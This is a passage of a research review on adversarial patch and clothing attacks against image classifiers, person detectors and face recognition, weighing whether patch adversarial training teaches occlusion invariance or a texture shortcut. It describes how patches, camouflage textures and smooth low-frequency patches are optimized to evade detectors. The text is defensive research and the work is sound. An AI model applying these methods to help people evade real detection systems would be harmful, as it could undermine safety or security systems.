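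The training also saves time by using each pass through the detector to get the gradients for the weights, δ_p and δ_g together. It repeats this eight times on the same images, and each step changes patch pixels by 8 levels. Rao and colleagues freeze the model while they optimize a patch, whereas PBCAT keeps updating the model during the search. Li and colleagues start from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, which they consider necessary for detectors.

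### Results against patches and clothing

Li and colleagues tested the detectors with three attacks. AdvPatch puts a square patch whose pixels can be set freely on each person. AdvTexture covers a person's clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT does the same with a pattern that has to resemble camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, they rendered a 3D figure wearing the pattern in front of photographed backgrounds.

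The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN. The attacker re-optimized each patch and texture against the detector in its row, with full access to that detector's gradients.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
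| Random half of the cells, and faint noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(In their ablation tables, which compare versions of the method with parts removed or changed, Li and colleagues print 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the full method against AdvTexture.)

Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against AdvPatch. The detector's near-zero scores on clothing are therefore no evidence that it learned a patch-texture shortcut, which should at least have protected it against AdvPatch. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results on clothing to the small area of the training patches, but this doesn't explain the result on AdvPatch. The detector that Liu and colleagues tested also gained only about 4 points from patch adversarial training. The successes of Rao, Metzen and their colleagues with classifiers evidently don't carry over easily to detectors.

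The third and fourth rows make a more informative comparison. Adding square patches to faint noise raised the score against AdvPatch by 17 points but lowered it by 6 against AdvTexture and by 20 against AdvCaT. A detector that had specialized in patches like those used in training would produce this pattern. However, Li and colleagues took the faint-noise detector from separate work and used it as released. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the noise limit of what appears to be the same detector as 8 levels, twice PBCAT's. The lower scores against clothing may therefore come partly from PBCAT's weaker noise.

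Full PBCAT does better against all three attacks, so it learned more than a response to square patches. AdvCaT is the closest of the three to a naturalistic attack, and the undefended detector almost never finds a person wearing it. The trained detector scores 56.4, even though the attacker re-optimized the camouflage against that detector and training included nothing similar. A pure texture shortcut would be unlikely to produce this result. But the trained detector scores 92.5 on the same rendered scenes without adversarial clothing, so the camouflage still lowers its score by 36 points.

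Some of the protection comes from the faint noise. AdvOD was never trained on patches and still scored 39.6 against AdvCaT, so patches and their selection account for at most 17 of the 56 points. Training on faint noise makes a detector less sensitive to small changes anywhere in the image. This could limit how much any one region affects the detector's output, but it is neither occlusion invariance nor a rule for spotting patches.

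### Cell size and patch size

The size of the cells affects which attacks the detector can resist. Li and colleagues varied it and kept the rest of the method the same, again re-optimizing every attack:

| Attack | 16 cells | 64 cells | Each pixel separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 78.3 | 77.6 | 67.4 |
| AdvTexture | 50.8 | 60.2 | 20.4 |
| AdvCaT | 46.2 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Going from 64 cells to single pixels lowers performance by 40 points against AdvTexture and raises it by 3 against AdvCaT. Selecting pixels one by one scatters the altered pixels, which should make the training patches look busier. This version is the best of the three against AdvCaT, though not by much. If the detector had simply learned to discount patterns as busy as those in training, this version should have been the worst, because AdvCaT's camouflage has to be made of larger areas of a few colours.

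Choosing the cells at random instead of by gradient had a similar effect, lowering the score by 49 points against AdvTexture (from the 63.3 in the ablation table) but by only 9 against AdvCaT. The two clothing attacks evidently exploit different weaknesses, and a single scale from busy to smooth does not capture the difference.

These scores also vary a lot between settings. The score against AdvTexture was 60.2 with 50 per cent of cells selected, but 19.0 with 70 per cent and 43.7 with 30 per cent. Li and colleagues give one figure for each setting, with no range over repeated training runs, and they compare the settings on the same attacks that they use for the main results. The best setting's score may therefore be partly due to chance.

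The pattern also does not hold across detectors. With FCOS, a simpler detector, PBCAT scored 55.1 against AdvTexture and 26.0 against AdvCaT, as expected if the model relies on texture and camouflage lacks the texture it recognizes. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, the order reversed, with 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT. The training recipe was nearly the same for both, except that patch pixels could only shift by 32 levels. Network design seems to matter at least as much as how natural the pattern looks.

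### Coverage and transparency

Clothing attacks differ from the training patches in area as well as appearance. In the earlier example of a person in a box 60 pixels wide and 80 high, the training patch covers about 17 per cent of the box, and PBCAT alters only half of the patch's cells, or about 8 per cent of the box. An adversarial outfit covers most of the body. A detector could be good at ignoring a small region, whatever it contains, and still fail when the pattern covers nearly everything between the neck and the knees.

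Li and colleagues tried training with larger patches, using 16 cells, but robustness fell, so the confound between area and appearance remains. Doubling the side of the patch, which would then cover two thirds of the box in the example, lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4 against AdvPatch, from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture and from 46.2 to 43.6 against AdvCaT. They suspect that the network lacks the capacity for this task and that large patches destroy too much of the object.

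Clothing is also an awkward test of occlusion invariance. People always wear some surface pattern, and an adversarial outfit leaves the outline, head and hands visible, so it doesn't cover the person in the usual sense. A detector invariant to the outfit would have to find people by the outline, head and hands alone. This is a reasonable goal for a person detector, but it requires more than ignoring a square patch.

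The other confound is that the training patches can change each pixel by at most 64 levels. A pixel with a brightness of 100 stays between 36 and 164, so a dark sleeve against a pale shirt usually remains visible through the patch. During training, the detector can often detect the object from what shows through, and it rarely has to manage without the region altogether, as occlusion invariance requires. AdvPatch replaces the pixels completely, so PBCAT's 77.6 against it does show transfer from translucent patches to opaque ones, but the training never directly rewarded ignoring a covered region.

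### Ready-made dog patches against PBCAT

Li and colleagues also tested PBCAT with a patch made by Hu and colleagues' GAN method, which they call NatPatch. They optimized the patch against the undefended Faster R-CNN, then pasted it unchanged into pictures given to the PBCAT-trained detector. They did the same with T-SEA, an attack that sets pixels freely.

| Patch, made against the undefended detector | Undefended | PBCAT |
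|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| T-SEA | 31.7 | 90.9 |
| NatPatch | 54.4 | 86.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that both patches almost lose the ability to fool the trained detector. NatPatch was the weaker attack on the undefended detector, lowering its score by 42 points compared with T-SEA's 65, but the stronger attack on the trained detector, lowering its score by 9 points compared with 4.5. PBCAT removed 93 per cent of the harm from T-SEA but 78 per cent of the harm from NatPatch. One would expect this reversal if part of the protection depends on a patch looking optimized.

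The reversal could also come from occlusion. If the NatPatch square was larger or hid more of the body, it would cause a larger loss even in a detector that ignored the content of both patches. Grey squares of the same sizes would have settled this, but the test didn't include any.

A rough comparison with Hu and colleagues' results suggests a broad benefit instead. In their tests, a plain grey patch lowered an undefended Faster R-CNN's score by 38 points, compared with 58 for a GAN-generated dog patch. If covering the person caused even half of the 42-point loss in Li and colleagues' undefended detector, then PBCAT, which lost only 9 points in total, must have become better at finding partly covered people, which a pure texture shortcut would not achieve. The two studies score detectors differently, so this comparison is a reason to run the test with grey squares but can't replace it.

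Because the patch stayed fixed, the 86.3 is weak evidence of how PBCAT would perform against an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker would repeat the GAN search on PBCAT's detector instead of the undefended one, using only the method Hu and colleagues describe. Adaptive results are available for AdvPatch, which lowers PBCAT's score by 18 points when optimized directly against it and by 12 to 15 when optimized against one of the other two PBCAT-trained detectors. None of the transferred patches did more damage than the direct attack, so these results show no sign of gradient masking, though masking could still affect a search through a generator.

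### A frequency filter combined with adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues' defence has also faced GAN patches, and it scored at least 89.62 against each of them. It has two separate parts: a filter that blurs suspicious regions, and a detector with adversarial training. The detector's training used only faint noise over the whole picture, so this is not patch adversarial training, and the score has to be read with that in mind. (The work isn't fully independent of PBCAT either, as the two papers share four authors.)

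The filter works on a grey version of the picture, in blocks of four pixels. For a block with values a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower, it computes three differences:

(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2 and (a + d − b − c)/2

The filter measures change in each block from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. It combines these measurements into one strength, the square root of the sum of their squares, and averages it with the strengths of the neighbouring blocks. If the average exceeds 0.17, the filter marks the block. It repeats this on two successively coarser versions of the picture, raising the threshold each time, and then blurs everything it has marked. For example, it marks a black and white checkerboard, which has a strength of 1 in every block, but not a fade that brightens by 0.01 per pixel, which has a strength of 0.01.

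This is again a handwritten texture rule, although it also catches contrast at coarser scales. Because it might blur a small figure entirely, Zhang and colleagues run the detector on the original picture and on versions filtered to different depths, then merge the boxes.

For two attacks they report each part separately, with the attacker re-optimizing against the full defence in each row:

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture |
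|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 0.21 |
| Filter only | 58.78 | 15.86 |
| Adversarial training only | 55.46 | 29.08 |
| Both | 88.00 | 70.08 |

Combining the two parts gives a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the contrast of the patterns an attacker can use. A low-contrast pattern can evade the filter, but training on faint noise makes the detector resistant to it, so the attacker needs a high-contrast pattern, which the filter catches. Their measurements support this explanation. Patches optimized against the adversarially trained detector had stronger contrast than ordinary image regions at all six scales measured, including the coarsest, where patches optimized against the undefended detector had normal contrast.

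Together the two parts also beat PBCAT's scores of 77.6 and 60.2 against the same attacks. So a system can be very resistant to patches without having trained on any, and we can't tell from PBCAT's resistance alone what its training patches contributed.

### What the ready-made GAN patches tested

The test with naturalistic patches is much weaker than the tests with AdvPatch and AdvTexture. Zhang and colleagues took five NatPatch patches as they were, each named after the detector it had been made against, and pasted them into pictures for their defended Faster R-CNN. The scores were as follows:

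| NatPatch made against | AP50 with both parts |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.67 |
| YOLOv3 | 92.07 |
| YOLOv4 | 89.62 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 90.33 |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.56 |

Nobody re-optimized these five patches against the defence, and only one had been made for the same type of detector. Zhang and colleagues don't report results on these patches for the undefended detector, the filter alone or the adversarially trained detector alone, so the result can't be attributed to either the filter or the adversarial training.

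Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the patches may have had little adversarial effect to resist. An undefended Faster R-CNN scored between 59 and 62 with the patches made against YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny, and 61.54 with a plain grey patch, so the content of those patches did almost no harm beyond covering the person. The YOLOv2 patch was somewhat more harmful than the grey one, with a score of 52.54, and only the patch made for Faster R-CNN was clearly more harmful, at 42.47. If Zhang and colleagues used the same patches, most of their test measured how well the detector finds people whose torsos are covered.

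Another experiment relevant to that question used a version of AdvPatch designed to slip past the filter. Every pixel stays between 0.415 and 0.585, so the patch is nearly plain grey. With the full defence, the system scored 92.71 against this patch, compared with 96.12 on clean pictures. The attack could have chosen a uniform grey square, so unless its search failed badly, covering people with grey lowers this system's score by no more than about 3.4 points. The NatPatch patches lowered it by 3.5 to 6.5. If the squares were similar in size, the content of the most harmful of the five therefore accounts for at least about 3 points, while that of the least harmful may account for almost nothing.

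The same near-grey patch brought the ordinary detector with the filter down to 58.78. A patch can therefore be very harmful without strong contrast or a conspicuous texture, and the adversarial training stopped this one.

Ready-made attacks can also make adversarial training look far better than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested the adversarially trained detector, without the filter, on videos of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes designed to fool an undefended detector. The adversarially trained detector scored 99.01 and 100. When the attacker digitally re-optimized the same kinds of pattern against it, it scored 29.08 and 39.59. Printing and lighting weaken physical attacks, which explains part of this gap, but the gap is still a strong reason not to assume that a detector scoring 86.3 or 89.62 would keep that score against a naturalistic patch adapted to it.

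### Flowers, features and searches without gradients

The question would be simpler to study with classifiers, because Rao, Metzen and their colleagues trained theirs on opaque patches, with no faint noise over the rest of the picture. *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (Doan, Xue and colleagues, 2021) describes a suitable attack, which searches a GAN for a single natural-looking patch that works on many pictures. Some of the results look like flowers. According to *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022), these patches succeeded up to three times as often as those of an earlier attack called LaVAN on the same pictures. A naturalistic patch therefore isn't always a weak test, although this result compares two whole procedures and so doesn't contradict the argument that requiring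 a patch to look natural removes some of the attacker's options.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use images that look even less like optimized patches. They alter the internal values of an image generator to produce adversarial features that a person can recognize, and use them to guess which associations a classifier has wrongly learned. To check a guess, they paste one natural picture, with no optimized pixels, into another and see whether the classifier gives the wrong label they predicted.

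Such copy-and-paste attacks would distinguish the two explanations well. A classifier that relies on recognizing the texture of optimized patches would not discount an ordinary photograph, so patch training should hardly reduce the attack's success. An occlusion-invariant classifier would give the same answer as if a grey square covered the region. The result needs careful interpretation because a pasted photograph of another object can make a second label reasonable, as with the patches that resembled traffic lights in Metzen and colleagues' tests. Casper and colleagues' attacks are therefore most useful when the pasted object is not an instance of the wrong label.

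Lapid and colleagues' attack could help check a patch-trained model for gradient masking. It searches a GAN's inputs without using the detector's gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it, although it may need many more tries than a gradient-based attack. In each round, it randomly changes the inputs, measures how each change affects the detector's output, and moves the inputs towards the changes that worked best. The attack also clips the inputs at 10 instead of 50 and uses a separate classifier to keep the patch looking like its intended class, because Lapid and colleagues found that patches otherwise tended to become abstract.

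## Smooth and low-frequency patches

A picture of a dog differs from an optimized patch in subject, colour and texture, so a model could fail against it for several reasons. A smooth patch allows a narrower comparison, because the attacker can keep the same optimization procedure, size and position and restrict only the patch's colours to gradual changes. If a patch-trained model relies on the busy texture of its training patches, a smooth patch should cause much of the harm that the training otherwise prevents.

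Attackers also have a practical reason to prefer smooth patches. A patch on a distant person shrinks to a few pixels, and shrinking removes fine detail first. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) steers the optimization towards low frequencies for this reason.

### Three ways to make a patch smooth

One method is the total-variation penalty. If p_ij is the brightness in row i and column j, the total variation is

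TV(p) = Σ |p_(i+1,j) − p_ij| + Σ |p_(i,j+1) − p_ij|

and the attacker maximizes L − λ · TV(p), where L is the model's loss and λ sets the size of the penalty. Take a row of four pixels. The stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, and the even fade 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 has a total variation of 1. Suppose the stripes raise the loss by 5 and the fade raises it by 3. With λ at 0.5, the stripes still win by 3.5 to 2.5. With λ at 1.5, the fade wins by 1.5 to 0.5.

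The total variation penalty discourages busy patterns, but a patch made with it may still be fairly busy. It also penalizes a hard edge as much as a gradual fade, since the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, as does a steady rise from 0 to 1.

A stricter method builds the patch from a few wave patterns. The discrete cosine transform writes any row of four pixels as a sum of four fixed patterns, from a constant to rapid alternation. An attacker who keeps only the two slowest can make rows of the form

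a + b × (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92)

A row of pixels built from only a constant and the slowest cosine is either flat or fades in one direction, so it cannot form stripes. For a 64 × 64 patch, keeping the eight slowest patterns in each direction leaves 64 adjustable numbers per colour channel instead of 4,096. The Fourier transform works similarly but uses sines as well as cosines. Clipping the resulting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 can bring back a little high-frequency detail.

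The attacker can also optimize a small grid of colours and enlarge it. If eight cells are stretched over 80 pixels, the colour can change only about every ten pixels. The cells either blend into each other or keep hard edges, depending on how the enlargement fills in the new pixels. Hard edges contain some high frequencies.

The method used to limit a perturbation's frequencies may not matter much. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) limited the frequencies of faint changes to the whole image in three ways, by keeping only some cosine patterns, by blurring, and by shrinking and then enlarging. All three gave similar trends.

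Smooth patches are still an imperfect test because they are generally weaker and can resemble real things. One of Metzen and colleagues' filtered patches made an undefended network mistake a chimpanzee for a police van, and the patch looked somewhat like a police van. Another had the characteristic pattern of a fire salamander. Low-contrast patches are also not necessarily smooth. The near-grey patch that Zhang and colleagues designed to evade their filter could still vary from pixel to pixel.

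### Face masks with a coarse colour grid

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), two of whom had helped develop the rectangular occlusion attack, tested the training based on it more broadly in *FACESEC*. They retrained five face-recognition networks with this method. Each network had to identify 100 people, with 150 training photographs and one test photograph per person. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and ran 200 optimization steps per face to make it name the wrong person.

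Two of the attacks set every pixel freely, one in an eyeglass frame and the other in stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about 20 per cent of the picture. The third attack coloured a face mask. Because cloth can't hold fine print, the attacker optimized a grid of only 8 × 16 colours, enlarged it to 80 × 160 pixels and bent it to fit the face. This grid has 384 adjustable numbers, compared with 38,400 if every pixel in the enlarged rectangle were set freely.

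After the retraining, the mask attack still succeeded against four of the five networks on more than 70 per cent of faces. One of the four, VGGFace, yet identified more than 70 per cent of people wearing adversarial stickers or eyeglasses. A network that had learned to discount finely textured regions would fail in this way, because the mask is coarse, with cells about ten pixels wide.

But the mask was already the stronger attack before any retraining. The table shows the range of each attack's success rates across the five original networks.

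| Attack | A separate pattern for each face | One pattern for 20 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | 98–100% | 2–62% |
| Stickers | 91–100% | 0–61% |
| Face mask | 99–100% | 56–91% |

All three attacks succeed almost every time when each face has its own pattern, so the first column can't show which is strongest. When 20 faces share a pattern, the mask is far more effective than the other two attacks. Its success after retraining could therefore come from its greater strength rather than its texture.

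Area alone is unlikely to explain that strength. Before fitting, the mask's rectangle covers about 26 per cent of the picture, not much more than the stickers. The mask covers the nose and mouth in one piece, while Tong and colleagues placed the stickers on parts of the face that matter less for recognition. The training rectangles in Wu and colleagues' original work covered 10 per cent of the face.

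Tong and colleagues don't report results for a plain mask, which would have shown how many errors come from hiding the lower face. The closest substitute is the result for FaceNet, another of the five networks. Retraining cut the mask attack's success on FaceNet from 100 to 24 per cent, so the retrained network still identified 76 of the 100 people. Covering the lower face therefore doesn't make identification impossible, and the colours probably caused many of the other networks' errors. This comparison is rough, because the other networks may be worse at using the visible part of a face. Their attack, as defined, also adds the colours to the face instead of replacing its pixels, so some of the face may show through.

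The FaceNet results are also evidence against a general texture shortcut. Retraining worked considerably less well against eyeglasses and stickers than against masks, although the pixels of the eyeglasses and stickers could be set freely, like those of the training rectangles. Different networks seem to have learned different things from the same training, and smoothness explains at most some of the results.

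### Filtered patches against patch-trained networks

Metzen and colleagues' filtered patches are a closer comparison, because filtering changes neither the patch's size nor its range of positions. Filtering only slightly weakened the attack on an undefended network.

Training on patches that started from noise raised accuracy by 53 points against the same kind of patch, but by only 19 points against filtered patches. Training on a single evolving patch raised accuracy against filtered patches by 8 points. Training on patches that started from pictures raised it by 46 points, so that network's protection carried over to filtered patches almost completely.

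The starting point of the attack could explain part of this. Metzen and colleagues list both noise and pictures as possible starting points for a filtered attack, but their table reports only the strongest result. Unfiltered patches that started from pictures brought the noise-trained network's accuracy to within 6 points of the filtered result, so the filter may account for only those 6 points.

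The results for traffic light detectors are more striking. All the detectors below had a mean average precision of 0.41 on clean scenes.

| Training | Noise-started patch | Filtered patch |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| One stored patch, one gradient step | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Ten stored patches, one gradient step | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Ten stored patches, three gradient steps | 0.39 | 0.35 |
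| Ten stored patches started from pictures, three steps | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Filtering the patch weakens the attack on the undefended detector but makes it much stronger against the detector trained with one stored patch. The trained detector resists patches optimized from noise almost perfectly, but does no better than the undefended one against filtered patches. A detector that relied only on recognizing the texture of optimized patches would behave this way. The gap between the two kinds of patch narrows as training uses more patches and more steps, and disappears when the stored patches start from pictures.

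Here too, the filtered attacks could start from pictures. A detector trained on one evolving patch scored 0.40 against patches started from noise, 0.29 against unfiltered patches started from pictures and 0.26 against filtered ones, so filtering made the strongest attack only slightly stronger. But it did make attacks succeed more reliably. Metzen and colleagues report that most attacks started from pictures failed against the trained detectors, while filtered attacks worked under many settings.

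Most of the harm came from false detections. Filtered patches reduced the share of real traffic lights found by the undefended detector only slightly, from 47% to 43%, and hardly changed it for the trained detectors. The training patches never covered a real light, so the detectors mainly had to learn not to see lights in the patch and had little reason to learn to manage without the covered region. Learning not to see lights is harder with smooth patches because a distant traffic light is also a small blob of colour.

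The filter's cut-off is also uncertain for the detectors. Metzen and colleagues describe a filter that works on the patch, which is 64 × 64 pixels for the detectors. A patch of that size has no frequency above about 45 cycles, even diagonally, yet they list cut-offs of 25, 50, 100 and 250. A cut-off of 100 would leave the patch unchanged unless it refers to cycles across the whole picture of 1280 × 704 pixels, in which case the patch could have about 5 cycles from side to side and 9 from top to bottom.

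If the classifier experiments counted cycles the same way, their cut-off of 12 would allow about 4.5 cycles across the patch and keep roughly a ninth of its frequency components. The classifier results would then be a real test of smooth patches.

Metzen and colleagues checked their classifiers for gradient masking with Patch-RS, an attack that doesn't use gradients. The network trained on one evolving patch was 26.7 per cent accurate under Patch-RS, compared with 41 per cent under the gradient attack started from noise, so masking probably explains part of its apparent robustness. The network trained on patches started from pictures was still 56.9 per cent accurate under Patch-RS and showed no sign of masking.

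### An analogy from whole-image training

Researchers have studied adversarial training more with faint changes to the whole image than with patches. Those studies can suggest what to look for in patch-trained models, but they can't show how these models behave.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker attacked ImageNet models with faint changes limited to chosen frequencies. Their low-frequency attack used only the 128 × 128 lowest-frequency cosine patterns out of 299 × 299, or 18 per cent. For comparison, they tested attacks that used the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency attack always worked better, so its success didn't come merely from having fewer numbers to search.

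Low-frequency changes were roughly as effective against adversarially trained models as against undefended ones. The training had mostly removed weaknesses at other frequencies. The four best defences from a 2017 competition alter the picture before classification, and adding them gave almost no further protection.

The effect disappeared on CIFAR10. An unrestricted attack fooled an adversarially trained model on 54.6 per cent of the images, while an attack restricted to the lowest 4 × 4 frequencies fooled it on 26.5 per cent. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker suggest that CIFAR10's 32 × 32 pixel images have too narrow a range of frequencies for the weakness to appear.

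*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) measured which frequencies trained networks use by testing them on pictures that kept only fine detail or only coarse structure. Some of the networks had been adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, and others with a limit on the total size of the change.

| Network and training | Fine detail only | Coarse structure only |
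|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 33.7% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50, limit per pixel | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-50, limit on the total | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| XCiT-S12, ordinary | 69.8% | 46.7% |
| XCiT-S12, limit per pixel | 37.0% | 39.8% |

In Gavrikov and colleagues' summary, models trained with a per-pixel limit do better on high frequencies and worse on low ones than models trained under the other limit. Both kinds of adversarial training always lowered accuracy on fine detail compared with ordinary training, most of all for XCiT-S12, a transformer.

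Other studies also find that adversarially trained models rely less on fine detail. Lukasik (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, reports the same shift in the filters that convolutional networks learn. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) finds that adversarially trained models have almost no bias towards high frequencies. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) treats the shift as a fault, because fine detail can contain useful information.

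Undefended models differ in how much they depend on fine detail. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the changes that a 20-step attack makes against different models. An ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR10 model, and its reliance on middle frequencies was more pronounced.

Patch training might have the same effect, making a model less sensitive to fine detail everywhere without teaching it to spot busy regions and discount them. That would be another explanation for a remaining weakness to smooth patches. But it should also lower clean accuracy, which in Gavrikov and colleagues' study fell from 75.8 to about 63 per cent for ResNet-50. Rao and colleagues saw almost no loss from patch training. When Metzen and colleagues used their method for each kind of attack on the same pictures, clean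 accuracy rose slightly with patches but fell from 55 to 48 per cent with faint whole-image changes.

The whole-image results also differ from the patch results in the effect of filtering. The network trained on faint whole-image changes that started from noise was right 42 per cent of the time, whether the attack started from noise, started from a picture or used the filter. With patches, training that started from noise left accuracy much higher against some of these attacks than others. A weakness to low frequencies in one setting is therefore poor evidence of the same weakness in the other.

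Sharma, Ding and Brubaker leave open whether models are inherently hard to protect against low-frequency attacks or whether training rarely produces such attacks. Metzen and colleagues' results favour the second explanation for patches, because starting the training patches from pictures removed most of the weakness to filtered patches.

### A sweep of the frequency cut-off

Neither Metzen and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues report results over a series of frequency limits. A direct experiment would keep the patch's size and position fixed, allow 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 cycles across it, and optimize a new patch against each model at each limit. It would include an untrained model and several plain fills. At each limit, the attacks would start from the same plain colours, noise and pictures, filtered to that limit.

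Suppose both models are right 90 per cent of the time with a plain fill, and the attack gives these invented results:

| Cycles allowed | Untrained model, correct | Patch-trained model, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 66% |
| 12 | 10% | 82% |

At 2 cycles, the patch's content causes a drop of 30 points in the untrained model and 24 in the trained one, so training reduces the drop by a fifth. At 12 cycles, training reduces it by nine tenths, from 80 points to 8.

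The 82 per cent accuracy in the example is a sign of a failed search. An attacker allowed up to 12 cycles can still choose the 2-cycle patch, which reduces the trained model's accuracy to 66 per cent, so 82 per cent can't be the worst case. With a perfect search, a texture shortcut would not show up as greater robustness at high cut-offs.

A second series of patches would avoid this problem by allowing only one band of frequencies at a time, such as 1 to 2 cycles or 8 to 12. The attacker then couldn't use a smooth pattern when the test calls for a busy one. Each band should have the same number of adjustable values, as in Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's comparison, so that a smooth patch isn't weaker because the attacker has fewer values to adjust.

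An occlusion-invariant model would lose almost no accuracy to the patch's content in any frequency band. A model that relies on a patch-texture shortcut would lose little in the bands that dominated its training patches and much more in the others. Repeating the experiment with a model trained only on smooth patches would show whether the pattern reverses. If that model resisted smooth patches but failed on busy ones, its protection would depend on familiar texture. If models trained on either kind of patch resisted both kinds equally well, that would suggest they had learned a more general rule.

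## Ordinary objects and neutral fills as occluders

Tests with ordinary occluders, such as lamp posts and grey rectangles, can help show what a model learns from patch adversarial training. If it learns to ignore any occluded region, it should lose only the information the occluder hides, and so recognize partly hidden objects better than an ordinary model does. A model that has only learned to recognize the texture of optimized patches should show little of this improvement.

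Nobody appears to have published a test of patch-trained models on ordinary objects or neutral fills. Rao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Tong and colleagues attacked their models in several ways, but always with optimized content. None of them reports how the trained models perform on grey boxes, pasted natural objects, hands, foliage or photographs of partly hidden things.

The closest result to a test with ordinary objects or neutral fills is the random-noise test in *IPG*, where the noise resembled the starting point of the training patches. The trained detector scored far higher on pictures with noise squares than on clean ones, as it did with its training patches. Something other than robustness to occlusion must therefore have raised the score.

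Most of the remaining evidence comes from models without patch training. It shows how much benign content can hurt performance and how to measure that effect, but not how a patch-trained model would score.

### Plain boxes, zebra print and pasted objects

The most useful numbers come from Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*. They cropped objects of 23 classes from videos and trained 14 versions of common classifiers on the unobstructed crops. For testing, they covered objects with white boxes, black boxes, noise, zebra print or objects cut out of other photographs.

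The table shows accuracy when the occluder hid more than half of the object. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, which split an image into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to weight each square. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network.

| What covers the object | DeiT | Swin | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% |
| White box | 72.8% | 72.2% | 50.3% |
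| Black box | 74.8% | 78.5% | 54.0% |
| Noise | 78.5% | 77.1% | 46.0% |
| Zebra print | 35.9% | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| Pasted object | 73.1% | 69.8% | 41.3% |

These figures separate the effect of occlusion from the effect of the occluder's content. With black as the neutral fill, DeiT loses 86.2 − 74.8 = 11.4 points to occlusion and Swin loses 89.1 − 78.5 = 10.6. When zebra print replaces black, DeiT loses a further 74.8 − 35.9 = 38.9 points and Swin a further 78.5 − 76.2 = 2.3. Someone who tested only with black boxes would rate the two models about equally robust, although the further loss from zebra print is about 17 times as large for DeiT as for Swin.

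The choice of fill matters more for Swin than for DeiT. With white as the neutral fill, Swin's loss from occlusion rises to 16.9 points, and zebra print does 4.0 points less harm than plain white. DeiT's figures hardly change, with a loss of 13.4 points from occlusion and a further 36.9 from zebra print. Swin is also sensitive to content, since pasted objects make it lose 8.7 points more than a black box does, compared with 1.7 for DeiT.

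Zebra print is an awkward occluder because "zebra" is one of the 23 classes. If DeiT answered "zebra" when stripes covered most of a dog, its mistake was understandable. Kassaw and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the stripes caused.

DeiT was more accurate with noise than with either plain box, even though it had no patch training. High accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from patch training. The size of the box also matters. When less than half of the object was hidden, a black box did not lower DeiT's accuracy, while zebra print still lowered it from 86.2 to 70.8 per cent.

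Kassaw and colleagues also tested photographs in which real things partly hid the object. With more than half of the object hidden, DeiT scored 57.4 per cent and Swin 59.4, well below their scores with black boxes. The black boxes were added to different photographs, so the gap may have causes other than the occluder. In some of the photographs with real occluders, for example, one animal stands in front of another of the same kind.

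They conclude that artificial occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking models. Their statistical test supports this, since all six kinds of occluder put the 14 versions in similar order. But occluders that produce similar rankings can still cause different losses, as the zebra print shows, and a test of occlusion invariance depends on the losses.

Even a model that ignored every occluder would lose some accuracy, and human performance gives a rough estimate of how much. On 552 of the pictures, human accuracy fell from 94.7 per cent when nothing was hidden to 80.0 per cent when real occluders hid more than half of the object. A version of Swin fell from 94.0 to 77.2 per cent on the same pictures, so most of its loss was probably unavoidable.

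Swin did much worse than people when the occluder was a fine grid or a set of thin lines, which stand in for fences and leaves. It would be informative to test a patch-trained model on these occluders. If it had learned to discount busy regions, it might cope better than an ordinary model with leaves but no better with a plain umbrella. It might also discard the parts of the object visible between the leaves, which people evidently use.

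### Dropping squares from the picture

Other experiments remove many small squares instead of covering one large area. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet images into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and set a random selection of them to zero, a method they call PatchDrop. With half the squares removed, a small version of DeiT still classified 70 per cent of the images correctly, compared with only 0.1 per cent for ResNet-50.

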